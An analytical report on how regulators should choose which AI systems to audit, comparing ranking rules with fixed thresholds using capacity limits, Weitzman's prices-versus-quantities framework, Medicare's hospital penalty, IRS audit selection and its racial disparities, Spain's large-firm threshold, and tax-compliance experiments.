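Suppose every system's score is only 30 per cent of its true p. In the mixed field, the four risky systems now score 0.09 and the others 0.006. The absolute rule selects none of them and gains nothing, while the relative rule selects the same four systems and still gains 8. If all 20 systems have a true p of 0.30, they all score 0.09, so the absolute rule misses the whole gain of 40 while the relative rule gains 8.

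Errors in the other direction also favour the relative rule. If the regulator's method adds 0.10 to every estimate, the safe systems in the mixed field are estimated at 0.12. The absolute rule then selects all 20 systems and loses 4.8, because the 16 wasted audits lose more than the four useful ones gain. The relative rule still gains 8.

When an absolute rule selects no systems, the regulator is also slow to discover that the scores are too low. If it audited 25 systems that scored 0.09, it would expect to find two or three serious flaws but would actually find seven or eight. Under the absolute rule, it never audits systems with that score, so it doesn't collect this evidence.

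These examples optimistically assume that the ranking is right. If it were no better than chance, four audits in the mixed field would lose about 1 on average, because the average p there is only 0.076. The relative rule protects against errors that affect all systems alike, such as a test that understates every model's abilities by the same proportion, but not against errors that affect only some systems, such as a test that one developer has learned to game.

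### A threshold that rises with demand

If the regulator can carry out at most K audits, the best policy is an absolute rule whose threshold rises when more than K systems pass it. Moving an audit from a system with a lower p to one with a higher p always increases the expected gain, so the regulator should audit systems in descending order of p. It should stop when it has done K audits or when p falls to 0.10, whichever comes first.

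For example, suppose 12 of the 20 systems have probabilities above 0.10, running from 0.12 to 0.34 in steps of 0.02, and the regulator can do eight audits. It audits the systems from 0.34 down to 0.20. The ninth system has a p of 0.18, so an audit of it would gain 0.8 if there were staff to do it. Economists call this the shadow price of capacity, and write it as λ. The regulator should audit a system when

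p > (1 + λ) / 10

With λ at 0.8, the threshold is 0.18. If the regulator has spare staff, λ is zero and the threshold falls back to 0.10.

"Audit the top 8" is therefore the best policy whenever at least eight systems are above the break-even point of 0.10. When fewer are, the relative rule also selects systems below that point. In the mixed field, four of the eight audits would be useful and four wasteful.

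*Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of this result for cases where the cost varies from person to person. The best policy ranks people by the expected benefit of treatment divided by its expected cost, and treats them in that order. If the budget can't cover everyone who would benefit, the threshold for treatment rises until the policy spends exactly the budget. If several people tie at the threshold, the policy picks among them at random. In the risky field with staff for eight audits, all 20 systems tie, so the best policy is a lottery that gives each a 40 per cent chance of an audit.

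Ranking cases by benefit per unit of resources can produce a different order than ranking them by benefit alone. Kalashnov and colleagues describe a hospital with 100 intensive-care beds and two types of patient. Type A patients gain 10 percentage points in their chance of survival but need a bed for 20 days, while type B patients gain 5 points and need only 5 days. Filling the beds with type A patients saves one life every two days, compared with one every day for type B. Similarly, a regulator that ranks AI systems by risk alone could spend most of its budget on a few very large systems when many smaller audits would avert more harm.

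The policy also helps a regulator whose budget changes. When the budget grows, every system that already qualified for an audit still qualifies, and the extra money goes to auditing the next systems on the list. The regulator can therefore rank systems once and decide later how many to audit.

Health economists have used the same idea since 1973. According to *Cost-effectiveness thresholds or decision-making threshold*, Weinstein and Zeckhauser proposed a "critical ratio" of cost to health benefit, set by a limited budget. Only treatments with a lower ratio would receive money.

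The shadow price also indicates when to hire more auditors. In the risky field with staff for eight audits, a ninth would gain 2, so the regulator could pay up to three times the normal cost of an audit and still break even. In the mixed field, a fifth audit has no value. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares extra capacity with better predictions in programmes that identify the people in greatest need. It finds that expanding capacity is very effective when capacity is small, and probably worthwhile at least until the programme can screen as many people as are in need. Better predictions matter more when the existing ones are poor. The risky field should contain about six systems with serious flaws, so by that standard the regulator needs staff for at least six audits. It should hire enough for many more, because its scores cannot show which systems have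 the flaws.

### Prices and quantities

Regulators often cannot adjust a rule as conditions change. They may have to choose a year in advance between a fixed threshold and a fixed number of audits, without knowing how risky the field will be. Economists have studied a similar choice since Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) whether a government should control an activity by setting its price or its quantity. To reduce pollution, for example, a government could tax emissions or cap them.

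If the government knows all the costs and benefits, it can get the same result either way. The difference comes from uncertainty about costs. A fixed tax leads firms to clean up less than expected when cleaning up turns out to be expensive, whereas a fixed cap makes them clean up by the planned amount at any cost. Weitzman calculated the expected advantage of prices over quantities as approximately

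Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve, and B″, which is negative, is the slope of the marginal benefit curve. Prices are better when Δ is positive. Quantities are better if and only if the marginal benefit curve is steeper than the marginal cost curve. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is independent of uncertainty about costs.

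Weitzman gives the example of a river in which slightly more pollution would make swimming unsafe. The benefit of clean water changes sharply at that point, so a cap on pollution is safer than a tax. For climate change, however, Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that the carbon dioxide the world emits in five or ten years is a tiny fraction of the total in the atmosphere. The benefit of cutting one more tonne is therefore nearly constant over that period, which strongly favours a tax.

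Weitzman did not write about audits, so this is an analogy. A fixed threshold resembles a price because it sets the minimum benefit an audit must have and lets the number of audits vary. A fixed number of audits is a quantity. But firms respond to a tax according to their costs, while an audit threshold selects systems by the benefit of auditing them, so costs and benefits swap places in the formula. A fixed threshold is better when the benefit of each additional audit falls more steeply than its cost rises, and a fixed number is better when the cost rises more steeply.

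Suppose the benefit of an audit falls by 0.5 with each step down the ranking, and the regulator has chosen either a threshold or a fixed number of audits that is right for an average year. If a new weakness is discovered that raises the benefit of every audit by 3, the threshold adds six audits, while the fixed number adds none.

| Rise in cost with each further audit | Best number of extra audits | Loss from fixed threshold | Loss from fixed number |
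|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

Losses are measured against the best response. If auditors are easy to hire, the fixed threshold loses less. If each extra audit means competing for a few specialists, the fixed number loses less, because the threshold leads to far too much spending. There are only a few hundred specialists in AI safety evaluation, so the second case is probably closer to today's situation, at least for the most thorough audits. That would change as the profession grew.

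Auditing a fixed number of systems also makes more sense when many systems have similar scores, because under an absolute standard a small rise in risk would push many of them over the threshold at once.

Weitzman observed that prices and quantities give nearly the same result when producers have fixed capacity, because output hardly changes under either. This does not carry over to audits, where the regulator has the fixed capacity and a threshold does not depend on it. The two rules can then give very different results, as in the risky field, where the relative rule selects four systems and the threshold selects 20. The analogy also assumes that scores reflect changes in risk. Weitzman's firms know their own costs, but if a regulator's scores were only 30 per cent of the true values, its threshold would respond too little.

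More recent work gives some support to fixed quantities when a regulator knows very little. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which shares its main title with Weitzman's paper, considers a regulator who knows the average harm or benefit of an activity but not which people cause most of it. The policy with the best worst-case result is then a minimum or maximum quantity for each person, even when much more complicated pricing schemes are available. If the regulator knows that the keenest users also bring the largest benefits to others, a uniform subsidy is better.

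This supports "audit the top 4" less than it might appear to. In Kang's vaccination example, the best policy is to vaccinate either everyone or no one by mandate, depending on the costs. The equivalent here would be to audit the whole field or none of it. A regulator mainly worried about the worst case would also have to consider a field where every system is risky, because a fixed number of audits would leave most of the danger in place.

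### Medicare's penalty for the worst quarter

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, has applied a purely relative rule to thousands of hospitals for more than a decade. It cuts payments to the hospitals whose patients suffer the most harm of certain kinds during their stay. The rule triggers a penalty rather than an audit, but it selects hospitals in the same way that "audit the top quarter" would.

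Section 1886(p) of the Social Security Act requires the *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains on its page of that name that each hospital receives a score averaging six measures, including infections from catheters and surgery. Hospitals that score above the 75th percentile lose 1 per cent of their Medicare fee-for-service payments for the year. The programme will continue under the payment rule for 2027, according to the Virginia Department of Health (2026).

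The score itself is relative too. In a worked example, CMS converts a hospital's result on each measure into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between that result and the average. If every hospital halved its rate on every measure, the average and the standard deviation would also halve, so the z-scores would stay the same. The same hospitals would pay the penalty, even though all of them had become much safer.

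The number of penalties has therefore changed little. Medicare penalised 724 hospitals in the programme's first year and 800 in 2019, according to a news report summarised by AHRQ PSNet (2019), and 728 in 2024, according to an opinion article in Healthcare Dive. The mix of penalised hospitals has changed more. The AAMC, an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, reports that the share of its member hospitals with a penalty fell from 43 per cent in 2022 to 27 per cent in 2024. Since the programme penalises about a quarter of all hospitals, other hospitals took their places. No hospital paid in 2023, because CMS suspended the penalties during the COVID-19 emergency.

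Most studies have found little or no effect on patients. One compared hospitals just above the penalty line with hospitals just below it, which should be similar in other respects. The penalty was associated with 0.16 fewer harmful conditions per 1,000 hospital stays, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.53 to a rise of 0.20. Penalised hospitals started with 2.72 conditions per 1,000 stays, so the study could not rule out a reduction of up to a fifth. It also measured only the effect of paying the penalty, so it would have missed any improvement that the threat of a penalty produced equally on both sides of the line.

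Two other studies looked for that wider effect. The University of Michigan's *Federal Program That Punishes Hospitals May Not Improve Patient Outcomes* reports that the rate of hospital-acquired conditions in Michigan fell from 133 per 1,000 discharges before the programme to 122 afterwards, but the researchers concluded that this improvement was no greater than existing trends would have produced. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, used national data from 2012 to 2015 to compare two types of surgery that count towards the score, colon operations and abdominal hysterectomies, with four groups of procedures that do not. None of the eight main comparisons showed a significant change in infections. Gai warns that billing codes are an unreliable record of infections, and that hospitals may have improved care for scored and unscored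 procedures at the same time.

*Evaluating the Effect of Financial Penalty on Hospital-Acquired Infections* (Wood, Beauvais and colleagues, 2024) provides the main contrary evidence. It compared penalised and unpenalised hospitals among 2,896 from 2013 to 2020. Gai reports that it found significant reductions but had little data from before the programme began. Chance may also explain part of the result, because some hospitals are in the worst quarter after an unlucky year, and their rates would tend to fall the next year even without a penalty.

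The relative rule may not have caused the weak results. The penalty is small, and according to a University of Michigan (2020) brief, the measures are not reliable or valid enough to justify it. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) used discharge records from 14 states to test how changes in the scoring method affected penalties. It found the penalties highly sensitive to these changes, which CMS usually announced after the scoring period had ended. A hospital could therefore improve and still receive a penalty because the formula had changed. Even with a stable formula, a hospital near the 75th percentile cannot know what score it needs, because that depends on how other hospitals score.

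Under an earlier rule, described in *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality*, Medicare stopped paying from October 2008 for certain conditions that patients developed in hospital. That rule was absolute, because each case counted regardless of what happened at other hospitals. *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2021) found that the rule was associated with a fall of 0.3 percentage points in surgical infections, or 3 per 1,000 operations, though deaths in hospital did not fall. This is not good evidence that absolute rules work better, because the two programmes differ in other ways and six of Gai's eight comparisons were consistent with a fall of the same size under the relative penalty.

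### Are audits of a safe field wasted?

The 20-system example counts only the flaws that auditors find. Audits can also show a regulator whether its scores are right, and the prospect of an audit can make developers more careful, so auditing the top-ranked systems in a safe field may be worth more than the table suggests. Four audits there lose 3.2, so these benefits would have to be worth at least that much for the audits to break even.

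Auditing a few systems can reveal whether the risk scores are wrong. Suppose the scores give each of 20 systems a 0.02 probability of a serious flaw, but there is some chance that the true probability is 0.30 for every system. The regulator audits four systems and, if it finds any serious flaw, audits the other 16 as well. If the field is really risky, the first four audits have a 76 per cent chance of finding a flaw, and the policy gains about 32 on average. If the field is really safe, there is an 8 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the policy loses about 4. The four audits are therefore worthwhile if the regulator thinks the chance that its scores are wrong in this way is above about 11 or 12 per cent.

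That is a low bar for AI, because methods of measuring risk are new and developers keep changing their systems. But the calculation holds only if the regulator acts on what it learns. Under a strict "audit the top 4" rule, a regulator that found a flaw would still audit only four systems, so the information would be of little use.

The value of an audit also depends on the kind of uncertainty the regulator faces. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between checking cases directly and acting on predictions. It focuses on aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however good the prediction is, and shows that the amount of it in a population determines how much a direct check adds. If the scores are right, a field of safe systems has little of this uncertainty. One common measure for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 when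 p is 0.02 and 0.21 when p is 0.30. An audit in a safe field therefore reveals little about the individual system, and most of its information value comes from the chance that the scores are wrong.

A regulator that audits only the highest-scoring systems learns how dangerous those systems are, but not whether it has given a dangerous system a low score. System G in the earlier example had a serious flaw but scored only 40, so audits at the top of the list would have missed it, however many there were. Auditing a few systems chosen at random from the whole field would test the scores more fairly.

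Deterrence alone would justify four audits if the prospect of them prevented 0.32 serious flaws across the 20 systems. This would require lowering each system's probability of a flaw, p, by 0.016, from 0.036 without audits to 0.02 with them, which is plausible.

An absolute rule can also deter, since a developer that becomes careless may cross the threshold. But a developer well below the threshold could take quite a lot more risk without facing an audit. Under a relative rule, some developer always ranks as the riskiest, so even in a safe field any developer might be audited next. In a risky field, the absolute rule threatens more developers, because it applies to everyone above the threshold while the relative rule reaches only a few. The experiments discussed below address how people actually respond. Medicare's penalty suggests that a permanent threat to the worst quarter does not guarantee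 much improvement, at least when the penalty is small and the score is unreliable.

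## How do tax authorities choose whom to audit, and who ends up audited?

Tax authorities have the same selection problem as AI regulators, but on a much larger scale and with decades of records. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received almost 163 million individual returns in its 2025 financial year and closed about 498,000 audits of all kinds, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). The IRS uses a relative rule for many of these audits, in which computers score the returns and examiners work down from the highest-scoring ones until they run out of time. Spain uses an absolute rule to decide which firms to watch most closely.

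### How the IRS scores a return

The IRS's best-known score is the discriminant function, or DIF. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal agencies for Congress, and its *IRS Return Selection Process* (1999) describes DIF as an automated system that scores individual returns by audit potential. A return has high audit potential if an audit is likely to find errors and change the tax due.

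To build the score, the IRS needs a set of returns whose errors it already knows. It gets these from research audits, now run through its National Research Program. The programme divides taxpayers into groups, draws returns at random from each group, and has examiners check them almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports about 13,500 to 15,500 research audits a year for 2010 to 2014. Research audits made up only about 2 per cent of audits for tax year 2014.

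Statisticians then look for the items that distinguish returns with large errors from the rest. In its simplest textbook form, discriminant analysis gives each item a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an item such as business income, or deductions as a share of income. The weights, w, are those that best separate bad returns from good ones. The IRS's real formulas are secret, but Kauls explains in *The audit lottery, or preparing for the TCMP audit* that DIF also assigns numbers to items on the return and combines them into one score.

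Computers score each new tax return within its examination class, a group of similar returns. A high score means that the return looks suspicious compared with others in its class.

Finally, examiners review the highest-scoring returns by hand and decide which issues to pursue. GAO's *IRS Return Selection* counts returns at the identification, review and selection stages. In the 2013 financial year, the main field-audit programme for small businesses and self-employed people identified about 1.6 million returns as potentially the least compliant. It selected about 77,500 of them, or 5 per cent, according to GAO figures in FairTax's *GAO Faults IRS Audit Selection Process*.

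The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, has questioned how well the DIF score works. In one review, it found that in most examination classes, returns with the highest scores did not lead to higher tax assessments than returns with lower scores. The IRS disagreed, saying that its research audits support the DIF models. Both could be right, because TIGTA looked only at returns the IRS had chosen to audit, and examiners may have picked some lower-scoring returns because something else about them looked wrong.

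TIGTA (2025) reported that audits of 1,142 returns with combined losses of at least $100,000 led to an average assessment of $53,183, which was higher than the average for seven of the small-business division's ten field-audit strategies. Special projects aimed at such returns had also been more productive than DIF, yet the division still used DIF to select most of its audits. The $100,000 threshold is fixed, so an absolute rule with a well-chosen score may do better than a ranking with a weaker one. However, the average assessment doesn't show how much examiner time each audit took.

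### What happens to a ranking when auditors leave

The IRS's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of its 2024 financial year to 19,612 a year later and 17,517 on 10 January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. These totals include staff who collect known debts. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) reports that the small-business division paused new audits from March 2025 until the end of the financial year because it did not know what resources it would have.

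TIGTA reported that the IRS started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals in 2025 than in 2024, but the rounded counts Taxgirl gives, about 387,000 and 307,000, imply a fall of 21 per cent. A Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, puts the drop at more than 120,000 audits, which is more consistent with a 30 per cent fall.

A cut like this raises the score needed to trigger an audit. If the small-business programme had done 30 per cent fewer audits in 2013 and worked strictly down its list, it would have selected 54,250 returns instead of 77,500, or the top 3.4 per cent of the pool instead of the top 4.8 per cent. About 23,000 taxpayers would not have been audited, even though their returns contained the same errors.

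Audit rates were falling long before the recent cuts. Kauls, writing when the IRS still used an older research programme, put the usual rate for individuals at about 1 per cent. The rate was 0.53 per cent for tax year 2014 in Elzayn and colleagues' data. The IRS reports 0.5 per cent for 2016 and 2017, 0.4 per cent for 2018, and 0.3 per cent for each year from 2019 to 2021. Its figures of 0.3 per cent for 2022 and 0.1 per cent for 2023 may still rise because it has time to open more audits for those years.

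The fall was much steeper for some taxpayers than for others. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, found that the audit rate for millionaires fell by 61 per cent between 2010 and 2018, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. The IRS's own figures show the share of returns it audited at different levels of income, before subtracting losses:

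| Reported income | Tax year 2016 | Tax year 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 to $25,000 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| $10 million or more | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| All individual returns | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The IRS audit rate fell by more than two-thirds for people reporting $1 million to $5 million, but by only about a fifth for those reporting under $25,000. If the IRS ranked all returns on one list by the tax at stake, it would probably have dropped small cases first. The likely reason it did not is that it runs many separate programmes, each with its own selection method and staff. Audits by mail are cheap, while complicated returns need experienced examiners. The rate for the higher group also fell because the number of returns reporting $1 million to $5 million nearly doubled, from about 450,000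 to 868,000, while audits of them fell from about 13,600 to 8,200.

Policy can quickly change who gets audited. With extra funding in 2024, the IRS focused on people with incomes above $400,000 and started about 58,000 audits of them, up from 35,000 the year before. Audits of everyone else fell. In 2025, audits of the high-income group dropped to 43,000. Taxpayers' honesty probably did not change enough in two years to explain these swings.

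The IRS closed 497,621 audits in 2025, only slightly fewer than the 505,514 it closed the year before (IRS 2025), because many had begun before the staff cuts. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that revenue from audits fell by 35 per cent, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Taxgirl puts estimated enforcement spending for 2026 at $5.1 billion, down 29 per cent from 2025, so the score needed for an audit will probably rise further.

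### How the choice of score affects who gets audited

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, 780,627 ordinary audits and 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. That is large compared with the overall audit rate of about half a per cent.

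The IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each one was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first weights each return by that probability. It understates the gap because, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audited those who were actually Black more often. The second fits a straight line between the probability and the audit rate. It overstates the gap because the IRS more often audited people whose names and neighbourhoods are more common among Black Americans, whatever their own race. The researchers checked both claims against about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that include race, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

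Most of the racial gap in audit rates arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The gap was between 1.96 and 2.90 percentage points among claimants, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 among everyone else. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but in the researchers' main breakdown this explains only about a fifth of the overall gap. Racial differences in audit rates among claimants explain 70 to 73 per cent, although other reasonable breakdowns put that share anywhere from 32 to 83 per cent.

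About three-quarters of the EITC audits came from an automated programme that looks for people who claim credits they are not entitled to. To test whether this aim mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used the research audits of EITC claimants, whose true errors they knew. They ranked the claimants' returns in four ways and selected the top 1.45 per cent under each ranking, the share of claimants that the IRS had audited in 2014. Two rankings used the errors that examiners had found, which a tax authority could not know before an audit, and the other two used a statistical model's predictions.

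| What the ranking uses | Black claimants selected | Other claimants selected | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

The IRS's actual audit rates were 3.00 per cent for Black claimants and 1.04 per cent for others, very close to the rates in the last row. When the same people are ranked by total underreported tax, Black claimants are audited at a lower rate than others, and the audits find more unpaid tax on average.

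The two scores find different kinds of error. Credit overclaims often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, for example because the child lived with the taxpayer for less than half the year. By the researchers' lower estimate of the difference, 26.6 per cent of Black claimants made an error about a dependant, compared with 16.3 per cent of others. These errors are limited in size because the credit was at most $6,143 in 2014. Unreported business income has no such limit, and the claimants with the most of it were disproportionately not Black.

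Ranking by total underreporting would also cost much more. The IRS spends an average of $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income, and $23 to audit other EITC returns. Switching to this ranking would raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent, and the average cost of an audit about tenfold. On these averages, the IRS would find roughly $30 of unpaid tax per dollar spent, compared with about $150 in overclaimed credits when it ranks by predicted overclaims.

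A tax authority with a tight budget could therefore defend choosing the cheaper audits, but that defence leaves out the burden on taxpayers. In about two-thirds of EITC audits, the IRS withholds the refund until the audit is finished, and it generally rejects a claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply to its letter in time. Some people entitled to the credit may lose it because they don't understand the letter or can't find the right documents.

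This is stronger evidence about the choice of score than about relative rules in general, because an absolute rule that audited everyone with predicted credit overclaims above $5,000 would probably select many of the same people. The score doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS ranked claimants perfectly by credit overclaims, it would audit 2.31 per cent of Black claimants, below the real figure of 3.00 per cent. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that some of the data used for prediction, such as records of who has custody of a child, may be less accurate for some groups than for others. They could not test this on the IRS's real model and publish the details, because its workings are confidential.

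### Spain's fixed line

Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit monitors every firm that reports more than €6 million in revenue. Firms above that threshold face more frequent audits and more demands for information (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2012, *The Efficiency Costs of Tax Enforcement*).

Many firms stay just below the line. *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, a later version of the study by Almunia and López-Rodríguez, used the accounts of nearly all Spanish firms from 1999 to 2007 and found "substantial bunching" under €6 million. Bunching is an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. To measure it, economists sort firms into narrow revenue bands and use the bands further from the line to estimate how many firms each band would normally contain. If they expected 200 firms between €5.9 million and €6 million but found 260, the excess would be 60.

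A firm can stay under the line by selling less or by reporting less than it sells. Bunching alone does not distinguish between the two, but both show that firms will make an effort to avoid closer monitoring. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez 2018), the final version of the paper, finds more bunching in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. The unit's extra staff check the transactions that firms report, and they can do this much better when customers and suppliers have matching records. Firms with traceable sales therefore have more to lose by crossing the line, even though firms with few records can hide sales more easily.

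Because of this bunching, the rule misses some of the firms it was meant to catch. A firm with true revenue of €6.2 million that reports €5.9 million escapes the unit, while an honest firm of the same size does not. *Under the Radar* estimates that extending the stricter monitoring to smaller businesses would bring substantial welfare gains. Lowering the threshold would catch the firms that now underreport to stay just below it, but other firms would then have a reason to report revenue just below the new threshold, and the unit would need more staff.

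American taxpayers cannot bunch this way under DIF, because they don't know the formula or the cutoff score for an audit. Even if they knew the formula, the cutoff would change with other people's returns and the number of examiners. This makes avoidance harder, but also makes the system harder for outsiders to check. Elzayn and colleagues needed confidential tax data to measure the racial gap, and GAO criticised the small-business division for not clearly defining "fairness" in selection. With a public threshold like Spain's, researchers can at least see avoidance in the data. The next section discusses laboratory experiments that compare how honestly people report under each kind of rule.

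### Measuring the whole field with random audits

Neither DIF nor the €6 million line shows whether taxpayers as a whole are becoming more honest, because a tax authority mostly learns about hidden errors from the returns it audits. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the United States, the average extra tax proposed per closed audit fell from about $57,400 in 2024 to $53,900 in 2025. Taxpayers may have become more honest, but the mix of audits also changed. The extra tax proposed in field audits fell from about $23 billion to $19.1 billion, while the amount from mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion.

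Staff cuts can make taxpayers look less honest even if their behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a tax authority ranks 1,000 returns and would find errors in 80 per cent of the top 50 and 60 per cent of the next 50. With enough staff for 100 audits, it finds errors in 70 per cent of the returns it examines. If it loses half its staff and audits only the top 50, that figure rises to 80 per cent. Errors could also double among the 900 lowest-ranked returns without affecting either figure, as long as the ranking stayed the same.

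When a line is fixed, the number of cases above it changes as scores across the field rise or fall. But if people report their own scores, as Spanish firms do, a drop in that number could mean either that the field has changed or that more people are keeping their scores below the line.

Random audits avoid these problems because they include returns that look harmless. If 14,000 returns were drawn at random from the whole country and half contained an error, the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. That margin depends mainly on the number of audits, and would be almost the same in a country with 10 million taxpayers as in one with 160 million. Actual research audits sample some groups more heavily than others, so analysts have to weight the results before applying them to the population.

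The IRS uses audit results, other records and statistical models to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. It projects a gap of $696 billion for 2022, including $539 billion from underreporting, according to Taxgirl. The estimates lag by several years because examiners must first finish the audits. Elzayn and colleagues note that research audits also miss some evasion, especially among people with the highest incomes. Random selection removes the bias in which returns examiners see, but it doesn't help them find well-hidden income.

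For AI, the main difficulty would be the small number of systems. Suppose a regulator audits 10 of 100 systems at random and finds no serious flaws. Even if 24 of the 100 had a serious flaw, and auditors never missed one in the systems they audited, the chance of that result would be over 5 per cent. Combining several years of audits would give a more precise estimate, but many of the systems would have changed by then.

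## Do people comply more under a ranking or under a fixed cut-off?

Economists have compared compliance under rankings and fixed cut-offs using game theory and laboratory experiments, because tax records cannot show how honestly the same people would have reported their income under a different selection rule. In the experiments, students report incomes to a computer and keep the money left after tax and penalties. In theory, a fixed cut-off brings in the most tax. But in the most direct test, students reported about as honestly when the computer audited whoever ranked lowest as when it used a fixed cut-off.

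### Why theory favours a cut-off

Tax researchers call a threshold a cut-off. In the usual version, the tax authority audits some of the people who report less than the cut-off and nobody who reports more.

Whether evasion pays depends on the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. Kamijo, Masuda and Uemura (2017), in *Who is audited?*, set the tax at 20 per cent and the penalty at three times the tax due. Someone who reports 100 yen of income pays 20 yen, while someone who hides it pays 60 yen if audited and nothing otherwise. A person who cares only about the average outcome therefore does at least as well by reporting the income when the chance of an audit is one-third or more.

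Suppose there are four taxpayers, with incomes drawn uniformly from 0 to 1,000 yen, and the authority can carry out one audit on average. If it picks a taxpayer at random, each has a one-quarter chance of being audited. That is too low to deter anyone, so all four report zero income.

The authority can do better by never auditing reports of 750 yen or more. Three-quarters of taxpayers earn less than that, so one audit is just enough to give each of them a one-third chance of being audited (4 × ¾ × ⅓ = 1), which leaves them nothing to gain by lying. Anyone who earns more reports exactly 750, the lowest amount that escapes an audit. The authority collects about 94 yen per person, compared with 100 if everyone were honest.

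Reinganum and Wilde analysed cut-offs of this kind in the 1980s, and Sánchez and Sobel showed in 1993 that the best rule for raising revenue takes this form. An audit chance above one-third would waste audits on people who were already honest, and a lower chance would deter nobody. The authority should apply a chance of exactly one-third to as wide a range of reports as it can afford. The range has to start at zero, because everyone would make the lowest reports if those were safe from audit.

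The rule lets the richest quarter hide up to 250 yen each. Everyone audited is honest, because the only people who lie report 750 and so avoid an audit. An authority that judged its audits by how much evasion they uncovered would conclude that they were useless and stop them, and then more people would lie.

In practice, the authority must know roughly how incomes are distributed before it can set a fixed cut-off. Sanchez-Villalba (2008), in *Anti-evasion auditing policy in the presence of common income shocks*, points out that a fixed cut-off selects the wrong number of people for audit when incomes change across a whole trade. In a heatwave, pubs earn more than usual, so even evaders may report enough to escape an audit. During an outbreak of bird flu, honest chicken farmers fall below the cut-off and the authority audits too many of them. Sanchez-Villalba proposes using the other reports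 to judge whether the trade had a good or bad year. If most pubs report high incomes, a pub that reports a low one is probably lying. This makes the rule partly relative, because each pub's chance of an audit depends on what the others report.

### Testing the cut-off against a ranking

Kamijo and colleagues compared the cut-off with a simple ranking, in which whoever reports the lowest income in a group of four is audited. They chose this ranking as a simplified model of the IRS's scoring system.

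Under the ranking, a low earner has a good reason to be honest. Suppose everyone who earns less than some amount c reports truthfully. A person who earns c and reports it will have the lowest report only if the other three all earn more, which has a probability of (1 − c/1000)³. Honesty pays as long as this is at least one-third, so the highest income at which it pays is

c* = 1000 × (1 − (1/3)^(1/3)) ≈ 306

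Someone who earns 100 yen and reports it has a 73 per cent chance of an audit, so hiding any of it would lose them money on average. People who earn more than 306 yen can expect somebody else to report less, so they hide part of their income, and they hide more as they earn more. By Kamijo and colleagues' formula, a person with the maximum income of 1,000 yen would report about 480 yen under the ranking, compared with 750 yen under the cut-off.

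In theory, the cut-off is clearly better. The ranking would even bring in slightly less money than random audits (70.9 yen per person against 75), because random audits catch many evaders, who then pay penalties.

Kamijo and colleagues tested these predictions on 140 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. Each student played 20 rounds under one rule. In every round the computer formed new groups of four and gave each student a new private income between 0 and 1,000 yen. The students could not communicate. They were paid for three rounds chosen by lottery and earned about $19 on average, including a participation fee.

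The researchers also tried a second cut-off, under which anyone who reported less than 500 yen had a one-half chance of being audited. This rule should also produce one audit per group on average (4 × ½ × ½ = 1). The table compares the average share of income that students reported with the share implied by the theory.

| Rule | Students | Predicted share reported | Actual share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
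| Random audit | 24 | 0% | 51% |
| Cut-off at 750, one-third chance | 36 | 97% | 59% |
| Cut-off at 500, one-half chance | 40 | 85% | 64% |
| Lowest reporter | 40 | 79% | 66% |

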